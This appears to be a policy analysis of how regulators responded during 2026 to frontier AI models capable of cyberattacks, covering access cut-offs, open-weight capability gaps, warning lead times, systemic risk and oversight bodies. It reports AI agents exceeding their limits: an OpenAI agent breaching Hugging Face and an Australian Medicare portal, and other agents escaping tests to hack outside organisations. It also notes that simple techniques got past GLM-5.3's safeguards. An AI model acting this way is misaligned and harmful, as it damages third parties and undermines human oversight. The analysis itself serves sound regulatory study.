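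The expansion of Project Glasswing on 2 June narrowed the gap. Crisanto and colleagues list 14 new countries, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India and Japan. The new members included the New York Stock Exchange, Swift (the network banks use to send each other payment instructions) and ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency). Broadridge, which supplies technology to many financial firms, also joined in June. Three weeks before the expansion, ENISA had told S&P Global that the existing ways of disclosing flaws and distributing patches could become "structurally inadequate". South Africa and Hong Kong, whose bank regulators both wrote to firms about AI-assisted attacks, are not on the list of new countries, which may be incomplete.

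### The June cut-off and "sovereign access"

Ten days after the expansion, the US export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly foreign users could lose access to a model. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so a foreign member of Glasswing could in principle keep using the older Mythos Preview.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed about 100 vetted US organisations, including banks, government agencies and infrastructure providers, to use Mythos 5 again. Foreign users had to wait until 1 July. The vetted US banks were without the model for 14 days and foreign users for 19. The five-day difference did little harm by itself, but in mid-June foreign banks could not know whether the order would last for weeks or years.

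On 24 June, while foreign users were still cut off, APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey spoke about the danger of such a cut-off. Crisanto and colleagues report that APRA calls this danger "sovereign access" risk, and that it also sees frontier AI as a source of cyber, third-party and concentration risk.

A second supplier, the usual remedy for an unreliable one, may not protect a bank from losing access to AI models. A bank in Sydney that keeps an OpenAI model ready in case it loses Anthropic's still depends on the US government for both. An open-weight model would be safer in this respect, because a bank can run its own copy and nobody can withdraw it. However, the most capable open-weight model for cyber work in autumn 2026 was Chinese, and US examiners had begun to ask banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI. If a bank operates in both Australia and the US, using that model might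 resolve the Australian regulator's concern but raise a new one with US regulators.

Supervisors face the same risk. A regulator that uses a foreign model to test banks' defences could lose access to the model on the day a new threat appears.

### How far behind were open models?

A warning's lead time reasonably counts as over once an equally capable open-weight model is released, because the developer cannot monitor or recall copies.

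AISI published its first estimate of the gap on 17 July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The best open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

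If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between 7 August and 7 November. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight developers would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it had not tuned its test setup to maximise their performance. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model.

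Few regulators had these figures when they wrote to firms. The first public hint came on 4 June, when AISI official Andrew Strait said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). By then, APRA, ASIC, the British authorities and several others had already sent their warnings. The forecasts in circulation suggested that firms had more time. In May, Health-ISAC had written that Chinese companies would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which meant November at the earliest.

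Open models improved faster than that over the summer. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that it completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 22 for Mythos Preview in April. It was much weaker at writing exploits. On 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary programs, while the best US models did so 20 times on average.

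Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, giving only selected security partners access in the meantime. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights. The exact day is uncertain, but two weeks after the Axios article would be 28 August.

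Whether GLM-5.3 ended the lead time is a matter of judgement. Anthropic thought it did. Its researchers wrote on 29 September that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

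Epoch AI's estimate is a little more reassuring. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so it matches the best closed models available in January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The gap in cyber skills was also wider than the four months Epoch AI had measured across all abilities in May.

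But an open model can be dangerous without matching Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Every exploit needed only one click from the victim. Regulators had described a very similar danger in the spring.

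### How much time each warning left

The table counts the days from 7 April to each warning, then the days remaining until three possible end dates for the lead time. 7 August and 7 November come from applying AISI's range to Mythos Preview, and 28 August is the approximate release date of GLM-5.3's weights.

| Warning in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Days left to 7 August | Days left to 28 August | Days left to 7 November |
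|---|---|---|---|---|
| US meeting with bank chiefs, 7 April | 0 | 122 | 143 | 214 |
| Canadian meeting, 10 April | 3 | 119 | 140 | 211 |
| Ofcom's letters, 21 April | 14 | 108 | 129 | 200 |
| South Africa's Prudential Authority, 24 April | 17 | 105 | 126 | 197 |
| APRA's letter, 30 April | 23 | 99 | 120 | 191 |
| ASIC's letter, 8 May | 31 | 91 | 112 | 183 |
| Health-ISAC's bulletin, 12 May | 35 | 87 | 108 | 179 |
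| Joint UK statement, 15 May | 38 | 84 | 105 | 176 |
| HKMA's circular, 2 June | 56 | 66 | 87 | 158 |
| NHS England's letter to boards, 10 June | 64 | 58 | 79 | 150 |
| Five Eyes agencies' warning, 22 June | 76 | 46 | 67 | 138 |
| ECB's letter, 7 July | 91 | 31 | 52 | 123 |
| Financial Stability Board's letter, 31 August | 146 | None | None | 68 |

Most financial regulators gave firms about three to four months' warning before GLM-5.3 became available. A bank that patches monthly could complete three or four rounds in that time, and could also change its patching schedule. The ECB sent its letter only 52 days before the approximate release date, and the action plans it requested were due on 31 October, about nine weeks after that date. This was too late to prepare banks for GLM-5.3, though the plans could still help against later models.

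Other industries needed more time to act on a warning but often had less. A power company that can restart a turbine's controls only during its October maintenance could not have patched them by late August, even if it had been warned on 7 April. There is no known public warning from FERC or NERC about Mythos-class hacking, so the table has no row for the energy sector. NERC did publish security advice for data centres and other large power users on 4 May. The US health agency ASPR issued its statement on AI and cybersecurity in October, at least 177 days after the Mythos announcement and a month or more after GLM-5.3's release.

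The earliest warnings also reached the fewest firms. Canadian authorities met the main banks on 10 April, but OSFI did not email a wider group of firms until 29 April, 19 days later. In Britain, 23 days passed between the CMORG meeting and the joint statement to the whole sector. In Japan, the formal request to financial firms came 28 days after the meeting with the megabanks. The United States had the fastest meeting, but its federal bank regulators had set no formal expectations on the subject by 29 May. The table's first row is therefore misleading for a small American bank outside New York.

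These lead times are rough for two further reasons. Some attackers did not have to wait for open models, because GPT-5.5 went on sale on 23 April and people sometimes get around a closed model's safeguards. But an attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 still has to pay for computing power, choose a target and avoid being caught. Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the risks began to materialise in October, when a wave of critical software flaws came to light. If so, firms had several more weeks than the release of GLM-5.3 suggests.

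### When the developer does not report an incident

Regulators also need to hear about actual break-ins, but OpenAI proved an unreliable source for one in July. Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, according to KQED. Willison (2026), who built a timeline from a conference talk OpenAI later gave about its investigation, found that OpenAI learned it was responsible almost by accident. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some of OpenAI's credentials, and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

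An Australian case took much longer to come out. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September, between 9 and 17 weeks later depending on the exact dates. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

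Many regulated firms have far less time to report incidents. British telecom companies must report urgent incidents to Ofcom within three hours, and EU law requires financial firms to report serious ones. But these duties apply to the organisation that was attacked, which can report only what it has noticed. They do not require the company whose AI agent did the damage to tell the victim or the victim's regulator.

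The delay also deprived Australian regulators of useful evidence. APRA and ASIC held roundtables on frontier AI with financial firms that winter, and in August they published what they had learned, along with a checklist for boards. By then, an AI agent had broken into an Australian government system, but the government did not yet know about it.

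## Were the warnings justified?

The regulators' practical advice to prepare to repair flaws faster has held up well. By mid-November 2026, the public record listed more than twice as many software flaws for the year as for all of 2025. Some bodies went further and argued that hackers with AI could destabilise a whole financial system. That has not happened, but eight months without such a crisis are only weak evidence against the argument.

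### How one model could threaten a financial system

Four bodies set out the larger argument between June and August 2026. Staff at the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system, each published an analysis. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which looks for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a report and a formal warning. As chair of the Financial Stability Board, Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors.

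The argument starts with software that many banks share. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) write that the main danger is familiar attacks that hit many firms at once, rather than new kinds of attack. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious break-in in any week. If they run entirely different software, three or more of them will have a break-in in the same week about once every 170 years. If they all run the same program and every break-in comes through a flaw in it, all ten will have one together about once every two years, even though the average number of break-ins is the same.

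AI models can also find many flaws in a short time. Banks usually assess each serious flaw separately to decide how urgent the repair is and what it might disrupt. This method stops working when too many flaws arrive together, according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). For example, if a team can assess 40 flaws a week but 70 arrive, its backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches nearly 400 after three months.

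Banks have also relied on the delay before attackers can exploit a flaw. Researchers who find a flaw often give the software's maker up to 90 days to write a patch before they publish the details. Attackers then used to need days or weeks to build an exploit, but the ESRB believes AI models can now do this in minutes or hours. Attackers can also work out the flaw from the patch, so a bank that spends three days testing a patch may be exposed for most of that time.

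Starting in 2027, Anthropic will shorten its vulnerability disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw before it is disclosed.

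A bank that rushes to patch its systems may shorten its tests, and a faulty patch can cause an outage without any attacker. The ESRB points to the CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which by some estimates cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. Bailey also warned that faster patching could create operational risks if testing and recovery procedures do not keep up, according to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*.

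Finally, a technical failure can become a financial one if customers lose confidence. A bank lends out much of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. If a small bank's customers could not reach their accounts for three days, some might move their money to a larger bank, and others might follow when they heard. The ESRB describes a similar sequence in one of its three hypothetical scenarios, in which criminals rob small banks and crypto companies. In the most severe scenario, a hostile state disrupts payment and settlement systems while spreading false information, then leaks its AI model so that other hackers can join in.

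The evidence is stronger for the earlier steps than for the last. Banks share software, and the CrowdStrike update showed that one supplier's mistake can disrupt many firms at once. But that outage did not start a run on the banks. The failure of the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025, which Adrian and colleagues cite as a case of technical trouble spreading to core markets, also did not start one. A crisis of confidence would probably require several important systems to fail for days rather than hours. The ESRB's scenarios are useful for planning, but the ESRB gave no probabilities for them.

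### What does an ESRB warning require?

The ESRB brings together the EU's central banks and financial supervisors but does not supervise banks itself. Its founding law lets it issue warnings and recommendations. A recommendation asks authorities for a particular response by a set date, and they must report what they have done or justify doing nothing. A warning draws attention to a significant risk, but the law sets no deadline for a response and does not require authorities to report back.

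The ESRB chose to issue a warning rather than a recommendation. It adopted its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) on 25 June and published it on 16 July. It called on authorities to protect payment and settlement systems, ensure that banks' boards take responsibility for the risk, and cooperate with each other. It also called for EU institutions to have timely access to new models. With a recommendation, the ESRB could, for instance, have asked every national supervisor to report banks' repair times by March 2027, and any supervisor that did not would have had to explain why.

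The ESRB's most definite commitment was to reassess the risk every quarter. Its warning still carries some weight, because many of its board members also run the authorities it wants to take action.

The ESRB was less clear about how long the danger would last. Its warning refers to a possible "permanent increase" in systemic cyber risk, but also describes a transitional period while defences improve over the next few years. The accompanying report predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers in the long run. The prediction of a difficult few years is easier to defend than that of a permanent change.

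Bailey's letter of 28 August was more cautious. He wrote that frontier AI "may have the ability" to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk (Muncaster (2026)). He wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal" (computers with nothing installed on them). He also asked governments to support the safe release of new models (FSB (2026)). Most bank regulators have no power over such releases.

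### The sceptics' case

Some experts doubted the warnings from the start. Alex Stamos, a security specialist, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview a "marketing schtick", according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*. Anthropic benefits if customers believe its models are unusually powerful. But it also gave up sales by restricting the model, and AISI, which doesn't sell models, found large improvements in its own tests.

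The four financial bodies relied heavily on the same AISI tests and on what the developers had published, so their agreement adds little new evidence, though it shows that officials found the existing evidence persuasive. The ESRB acknowledged that there was little data on how the models performed in real use.

Tests can overstate or understate a model's skill. AISI's first simulated company network had no active defenders, whereas a bank's security staff might notice an intruder and disconnect the machine. This objection is weaker now that two OpenAI models have solved AISI's harder network, though that is also a simulation. In the other direction, Adrian and colleagues note that Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a standard set of exercises, so Cybench can't show how much further the model's abilities go.

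Another objection is that hackers often don't need a clever exploit. Adrian and colleagues report that the vast majority of attacks detected in one industry study involved no malicious software. The intruders used authorised routes instead, as someone with a stolen password can. Exploited flaws also appear to have been the way in for fewer than a third of breaches in Verizon's 2025 figures. Better exploits would not directly increase the other breaches, so they may raise the total by less than the test scores suggest. But flaws were still a more common way in than stolen or misused credentials, so better exploits would still be a danger.

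Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. On about 15 tests, most of which measured how well models build exploits, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal in some early comparisons because those comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 major software organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so the rise may partly reflect more searching rather than better tools.

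Older tools had already done well on some of the same code. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security company Aisle tested small, cheap models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and the models reproduced much of Mythos Preview's analysis. Recognising a flaw in selected code is easier than finding it in millions of lines, so Aisle's result does not show that the small models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

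Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were not just hype and that, if they became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster. Most of the regulators' letters also gave faster patching as their central advice. That advice did not depend on whether Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws, because every known but unpatched flaw becomes more dangerous when attackers can exploit flaws faster.

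### What happened by November

Researchers and software makers publish most known software flaws in a shared catalogue, where each has an identifier called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another count for all of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributed most of what the company was seeing to AI-assisted searches.

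Forecasters had not expected this many CVEs. In February, before Mythos Preview, the security association FIRST predicted about 60,000 for the year, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000, according to Computer Weekly. By June the forecast had risen only to about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

However, the total is a poor measure of danger. It depends partly on how organisations keep records. Epoch AI (2026) notes, for example, that the Linux project began assigning CVEs to thousands of older fixes after it gained the right to issue them in 2024. The increase was also uneven. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found a recent, measurable acceleration at only 24 of the 100 organisations that issue the most CVEs.

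Counts of the most severe flaws differ. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the number rated critical rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day between 1 April and mid-May 2026. But Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. Either way, organisations have to sort through more flaws to find the urgent ones.

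VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at around 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws roughly doubled, from 48,150 to 100,222, the number exploited also doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers similarly found that the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100%.

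The evidence on whether attackers are exploiting flaws faster is mixed. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future said attackers took an average of 24 hours to exploit a flaw in 2026, down from 72 hours the year before (Carrier Management, 2026). But The Next Web reported that attackers had exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. That count was made before the autumn surge, while Anthropic's public list of flaws was still much shorter, so it doesn't show what has happened since.

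Some defenders repaired flaws quickly. Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. However, each large batch of fixes gives a bank or hospital more to test.

Many open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers, could not keep up. On 2 November, Anthropic listed 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in such software. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 to the projects but had recorded only 217 as fixed.

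The backlog was also growing. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded 15 more fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Some reports wasted maintainers' time. The curl project, for example, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received from Anthropic's scanner.

The figure of 217 understates what Project Glasswing achieved. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without listing them in the ledger (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). By 30 November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of its findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*), but that is only about 12% of the flaws it had disclosed. The backlog supports the ESRB's concern that people would find flaws faster than they could repair them.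 The backlog could become more dangerous when Anthropic's shorter deadlines take effect, because details of some flaws might become public before a patch exists.

AI has also been involved in real break-ins, not only simulated ones. The attack on South Korean banks is the most relevant to financial regulators, though CrowdStrike said only that the hacker had "probably" used AI agents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare portal, and Muncaster notes that other AI agents escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. None of these incidents caused a financial crisis.

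The total number of such attacks is unknown. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that attackers do not report themselves, and that breach data describes the type of incident better than the tools used. After an attack on a power company, investigators may recover the program the hacker ran but be unable to tell whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

### Why few disasters cannot settle the matter

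A warning that prevented an attack can look just like a false alarm. If a bank spends the summer installing overdue patches and no one breaks in that autumn, its customers can't tell whether the patches stopped an attack or no one attempted one.

A quiet period after a warning proves little about whether the warning was right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone in April gave the warning a 50% chance of being right. Suppose also that firms that prepared had an 80% chance of avoiding disaster for eight months if the warning was right, and a 99% chance if it was wrong. After eight months without a disaster, that person should still give the warning about a 45% chance of being right.

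The eight months also include a long period when few attackers had access to the most capable models. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Anthropic considered similar to Mythos Preview, became available only around the end of August. The ESRB expected the dangerous period to last for years, so it is too early to judge its forecast.

A warning can be reasonable even if the danger never arrives. It depends on what officials knew at the time and how much harm overreacting or underreacting would do. By this standard, the advice to patch faster and test backups was justified in April, because both measures also protect against ordinary hackers. Responses with greater downsides needed stronger evidence. NHS England's decision to hide its code and the US regulators' decision to postpone examinations both gave up something useful, and would be harder to defend if the threat was exaggerated.

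Several comparisons could help to distinguish a real danger from a false alarm:

| Evidence | If the danger was real | If it was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at similar firms that patch quickly and slowly | Slow firms suffer many more, and the gap has widened since August | The gap is about the same as before April |
| Attacks on flaws that defenders have already fixed | Hackers often try to use them | Hackers rarely try to use them |
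| Flaws exploited within a month of publication | The number keeps rising | The number stays near 200 |
| Old and new models searching the same code on the same budget | The new model finds many more serious flaws | Both find about the same number |
| Tests against active defenders | Models often succeed | Defenders usually stop them |

Comparing firms would be the most informative, but the firms have to be similar. Large banks may patch faster than small ones and also attract more skilled hackers, so a simple comparison could make fast patching look useless. A supervisor could instead compare banks of the same size that run the same software and check whether those that took 60 days to patch had more break-ins than those that took five.

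VulnCheck has found attacks in the wild on only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the flaws in time, or hackers may never have wanted to use them. Researchers could help to settle this by setting up honeypots, decoy computers that appear to have a particular flaw and record attempts to exploit it. Frequent attempts would favour the first explanation.

None of these comparisons tests whether outages would make customers lose confidence in the banks. Supervisors could test this by examining how much money customers moved after past outages, and whether they moved more when outages hit several banks at once or when an attack was the cause. If customers barely reacted even to long outages, the ESRB's most severe scenarios would look less likely, although banks would still have good reason to patch faster.

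## What could sector regulators add to AI-specific institutions?

Sector regulators know their industries and often have power over the firms in them, which complements the knowledge of models at AISI and similar bodies. But few formal links connect the two groups, and most of those are voluntary.

### Who knows what, and who can give orders?

AISI is part of a British government department. It has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release, so it tests what developers agree to give it. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, also depends on agreements with developers.

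President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept this voluntary approach. It creates no compulsory licence and requires no approval before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not name CAISI. The strongest US action against a developer in 2026, the June export-control order, relied on trade law, not on CAISI's powers.

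The EU AI Office has much more authority. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission, which includes the office, evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in the EU. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission doesn't expect to be able to test models' hacking skills itself until 2027. The ESRB points out that the Act applies once a company puts a model on the EU market or someone uses its output there. The Act may therefore not cover a model that an American company is still testing privately.

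| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office | Sector regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of models | Strong, from its own tests | Strong, from its own tests | Growing | Weak, though the OCC reportedly tried Mythos |
| Knowledge of the industry | Limited | Limited | Limited | Strong |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Strong for models on the EU market | Little, except over designated suppliers |
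| Legal power over firms that use AI or face attacks | None | None | Little | Strong over banks, weak over American hospitals and phone carriers |
| Ability to reach thousands of firms quickly | Public posts | Public posts | Public guidance | Direct letters, after anything from two weeks to several months |

The last row is less favourable to sector regulators than it looks, because AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview before any regulator had written to a whole industry. But a clinic manager is unlikely to read AISI's blog, while a letter from a regulator usually reaches someone who is accountable for acting on it.

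### Reaching developers through the banks they supply

The British and EU rules on critical third parties offer an indirect route to AI developers.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. Three EU authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, collected these registers and used them to choose the critical suppliers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. DORA gives them four criteria:

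- how much disruption the supplier's failure would cause
- how important the firms that depend on it are
- whether they use it for critical functions
- how hard it would be to replace

The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025. It named 19 companies, including cloud, data centre and network providers and suppliers of specialist financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). These companies face yearly risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the initial staff at about 30 supervisors, fewer than two per company, though national authorities also contribute people.

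Under DORA, the authorities can penalise a critical supplier that withholds information, but they can only recommend ways to reduce risks. If a supplier rejects a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. This threat is hard to carry out because it would also hurt banks that cannot easily replace the service. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over American cloud companies, even where DORA's list of critical suppliers named their EU subsidiaries.

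Britain has a similar regime, under which regulators recommend suppliers for designation and the Treasury decides. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Treasury added five more companies in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). All nine must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the broad principles that bind financial firms. One requires them to be open and cooperative with regulators.

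As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was known to be on either list. The authorities listed Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, as cloud suppliers. This may soon change in the EU. *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct supervision through DORA. *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports the same expectation.

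Designation would help most with banks' dependence on AI. Suppose 200 European banks used one developer's model to screen payments for fraud. Supervisors could ask how the developer would restore the service after a failure and how much notice it would give before withdrawing a model. These questions took on practical importance in June, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone.

Designation would do much less to protect against hackers. DORA oversight covers the services a company sells to financial firms, so it would not let supervisors block the release of a model that is dangerously good at hacking. It would also miss a developer that has no financial customers, even if criminals use its model against banks. Open-weight models are even harder to cover, because a bank can download one without signing a contract with the developer.

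Designation is also slow. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) estimates about six months from a recommendation to a decision. If British regulators had recommended Anthropic on the day it announced Mythos Preview, the decision would have come in October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Regulators would have to designate developers before the next such announcement, based on how much banks already rely on them. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) notes that the British programme allows for more designations over time.

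### Gold Eagle

The June executive order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearing house for software flaws with the NSA, CISA and others. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. In its announcement, the White House (2026) said the system had already begun to receive and rank flaws from several industries, but named no participating company. Anthropic was expected to take part, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

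A company that uses an AI model to find a software flaw can report it through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Automated tools remove duplicate reports, help check whether the flaw is real and rank it by urgency. Analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center can then work with whoever maintains the affected software. Gold Eagle is meant to pass the patch or other advice to government agencies and infrastructure companies.

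A clearing house could save open-source maintainers a lot of work by removing duplicate reports of software flaws. If 50 banks ran the same model on the same open-source library, a volunteer maintainer might receive 50 reports of one flaw. If the clearing house checked the flaw and sent a single report, the volunteer would have more time to fix it. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws, said such a service would have real value if the government ran it well, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

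But Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to report a flaw or repair one. It depends on companies' willingness to share what they find, which GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* identifies as one of its biggest challenges. Many people will keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maker, so the clearing house will see only a small share of them. Moussouris also warned that the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months.

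Banks also have a legal reason to hesitate. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that sharing flaws with Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A bank that reports a flaw in its own payment software creates a record of when it knew. If the repair takes 60 days, an examiner or customer might use that record against the bank. The Treasury helps run Gold Eagle and also contains the OCC, which examines many of these banks.

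The 2015 law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information may reduce this danger, but *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to check whether the law covers what they send to Gold Eagle and whether a contract could fill any gap. The government could also promise in writing that examiners will not receive a bank's reports from the clearing house. The electricity industry already keeps its information-sharing centre separate from enforcement staff for this reason.

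A central store of unrepaired flaws would also attract hackers. The Treasury has had security problems. In November, *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported an incident at its bureau that combats money laundering. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported that heads of US bank regulators had to defend their cyber practices to a House committee on 1 December after a breach of a Treasury system. Neither report concerns VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon runs, but such incidents could make companies less willing to share their weaknesses.

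Some critics would have given the job to CISA alone. Alex Stamos, who had been sceptical about Mythos, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had assigned this work to CISA and that the government should restore the agency's staff instead of building something new. He also thought private companies were already handling the problem well. Stamos works for a company that sells AI-related security, so he has a commercial interest in that view, but he is right that CISA is short of staff.

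Gold Eagle may be most useful at the end of the process. The government often knows which industries hackers are targeting, and it could combine that knowledge with a clear instruction to the firms at risk. Moussouris wanted the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the clearing house had helped. For example, it could measure how long small banks and hospitals now take to repair a serious flaw, then measure again after a year.

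### The taskforces in Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong and Singapore each put a financial regulator at the centre of their groups. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority leads the taskforce there and is working with banks on a new way to test how well they respond and recover. In Singapore, the central bank and the banking association share examples of AI used for defence and are developing guidance on detecting and stopping AI-assisted attacks.

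A regulator that leads such a group can use what it learns there to supervise firms. If three banks report that the same supplier is slow to patch, the regulator can ask every other bank whether it uses that supplier. Gold Eagle's organisers have no such power over hospitals or phone carriers. But the Asian groups are for finance, so a power company in Hong Kong would need another channel.

Crisanto and colleagues mention no AI developer in either group, but Japan's working group includes the local units of Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers can give earlier and more precise warnings, but they may also use their membership to sell products. A regulator could invite them to brief the group without letting them write its guidance.

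### Proposals for testing and access

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called in July 2026 for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before release and on recovering from attacks. Crisanto and colleagues report that he described such models as a major threat to IT security and therefore to financial stability.

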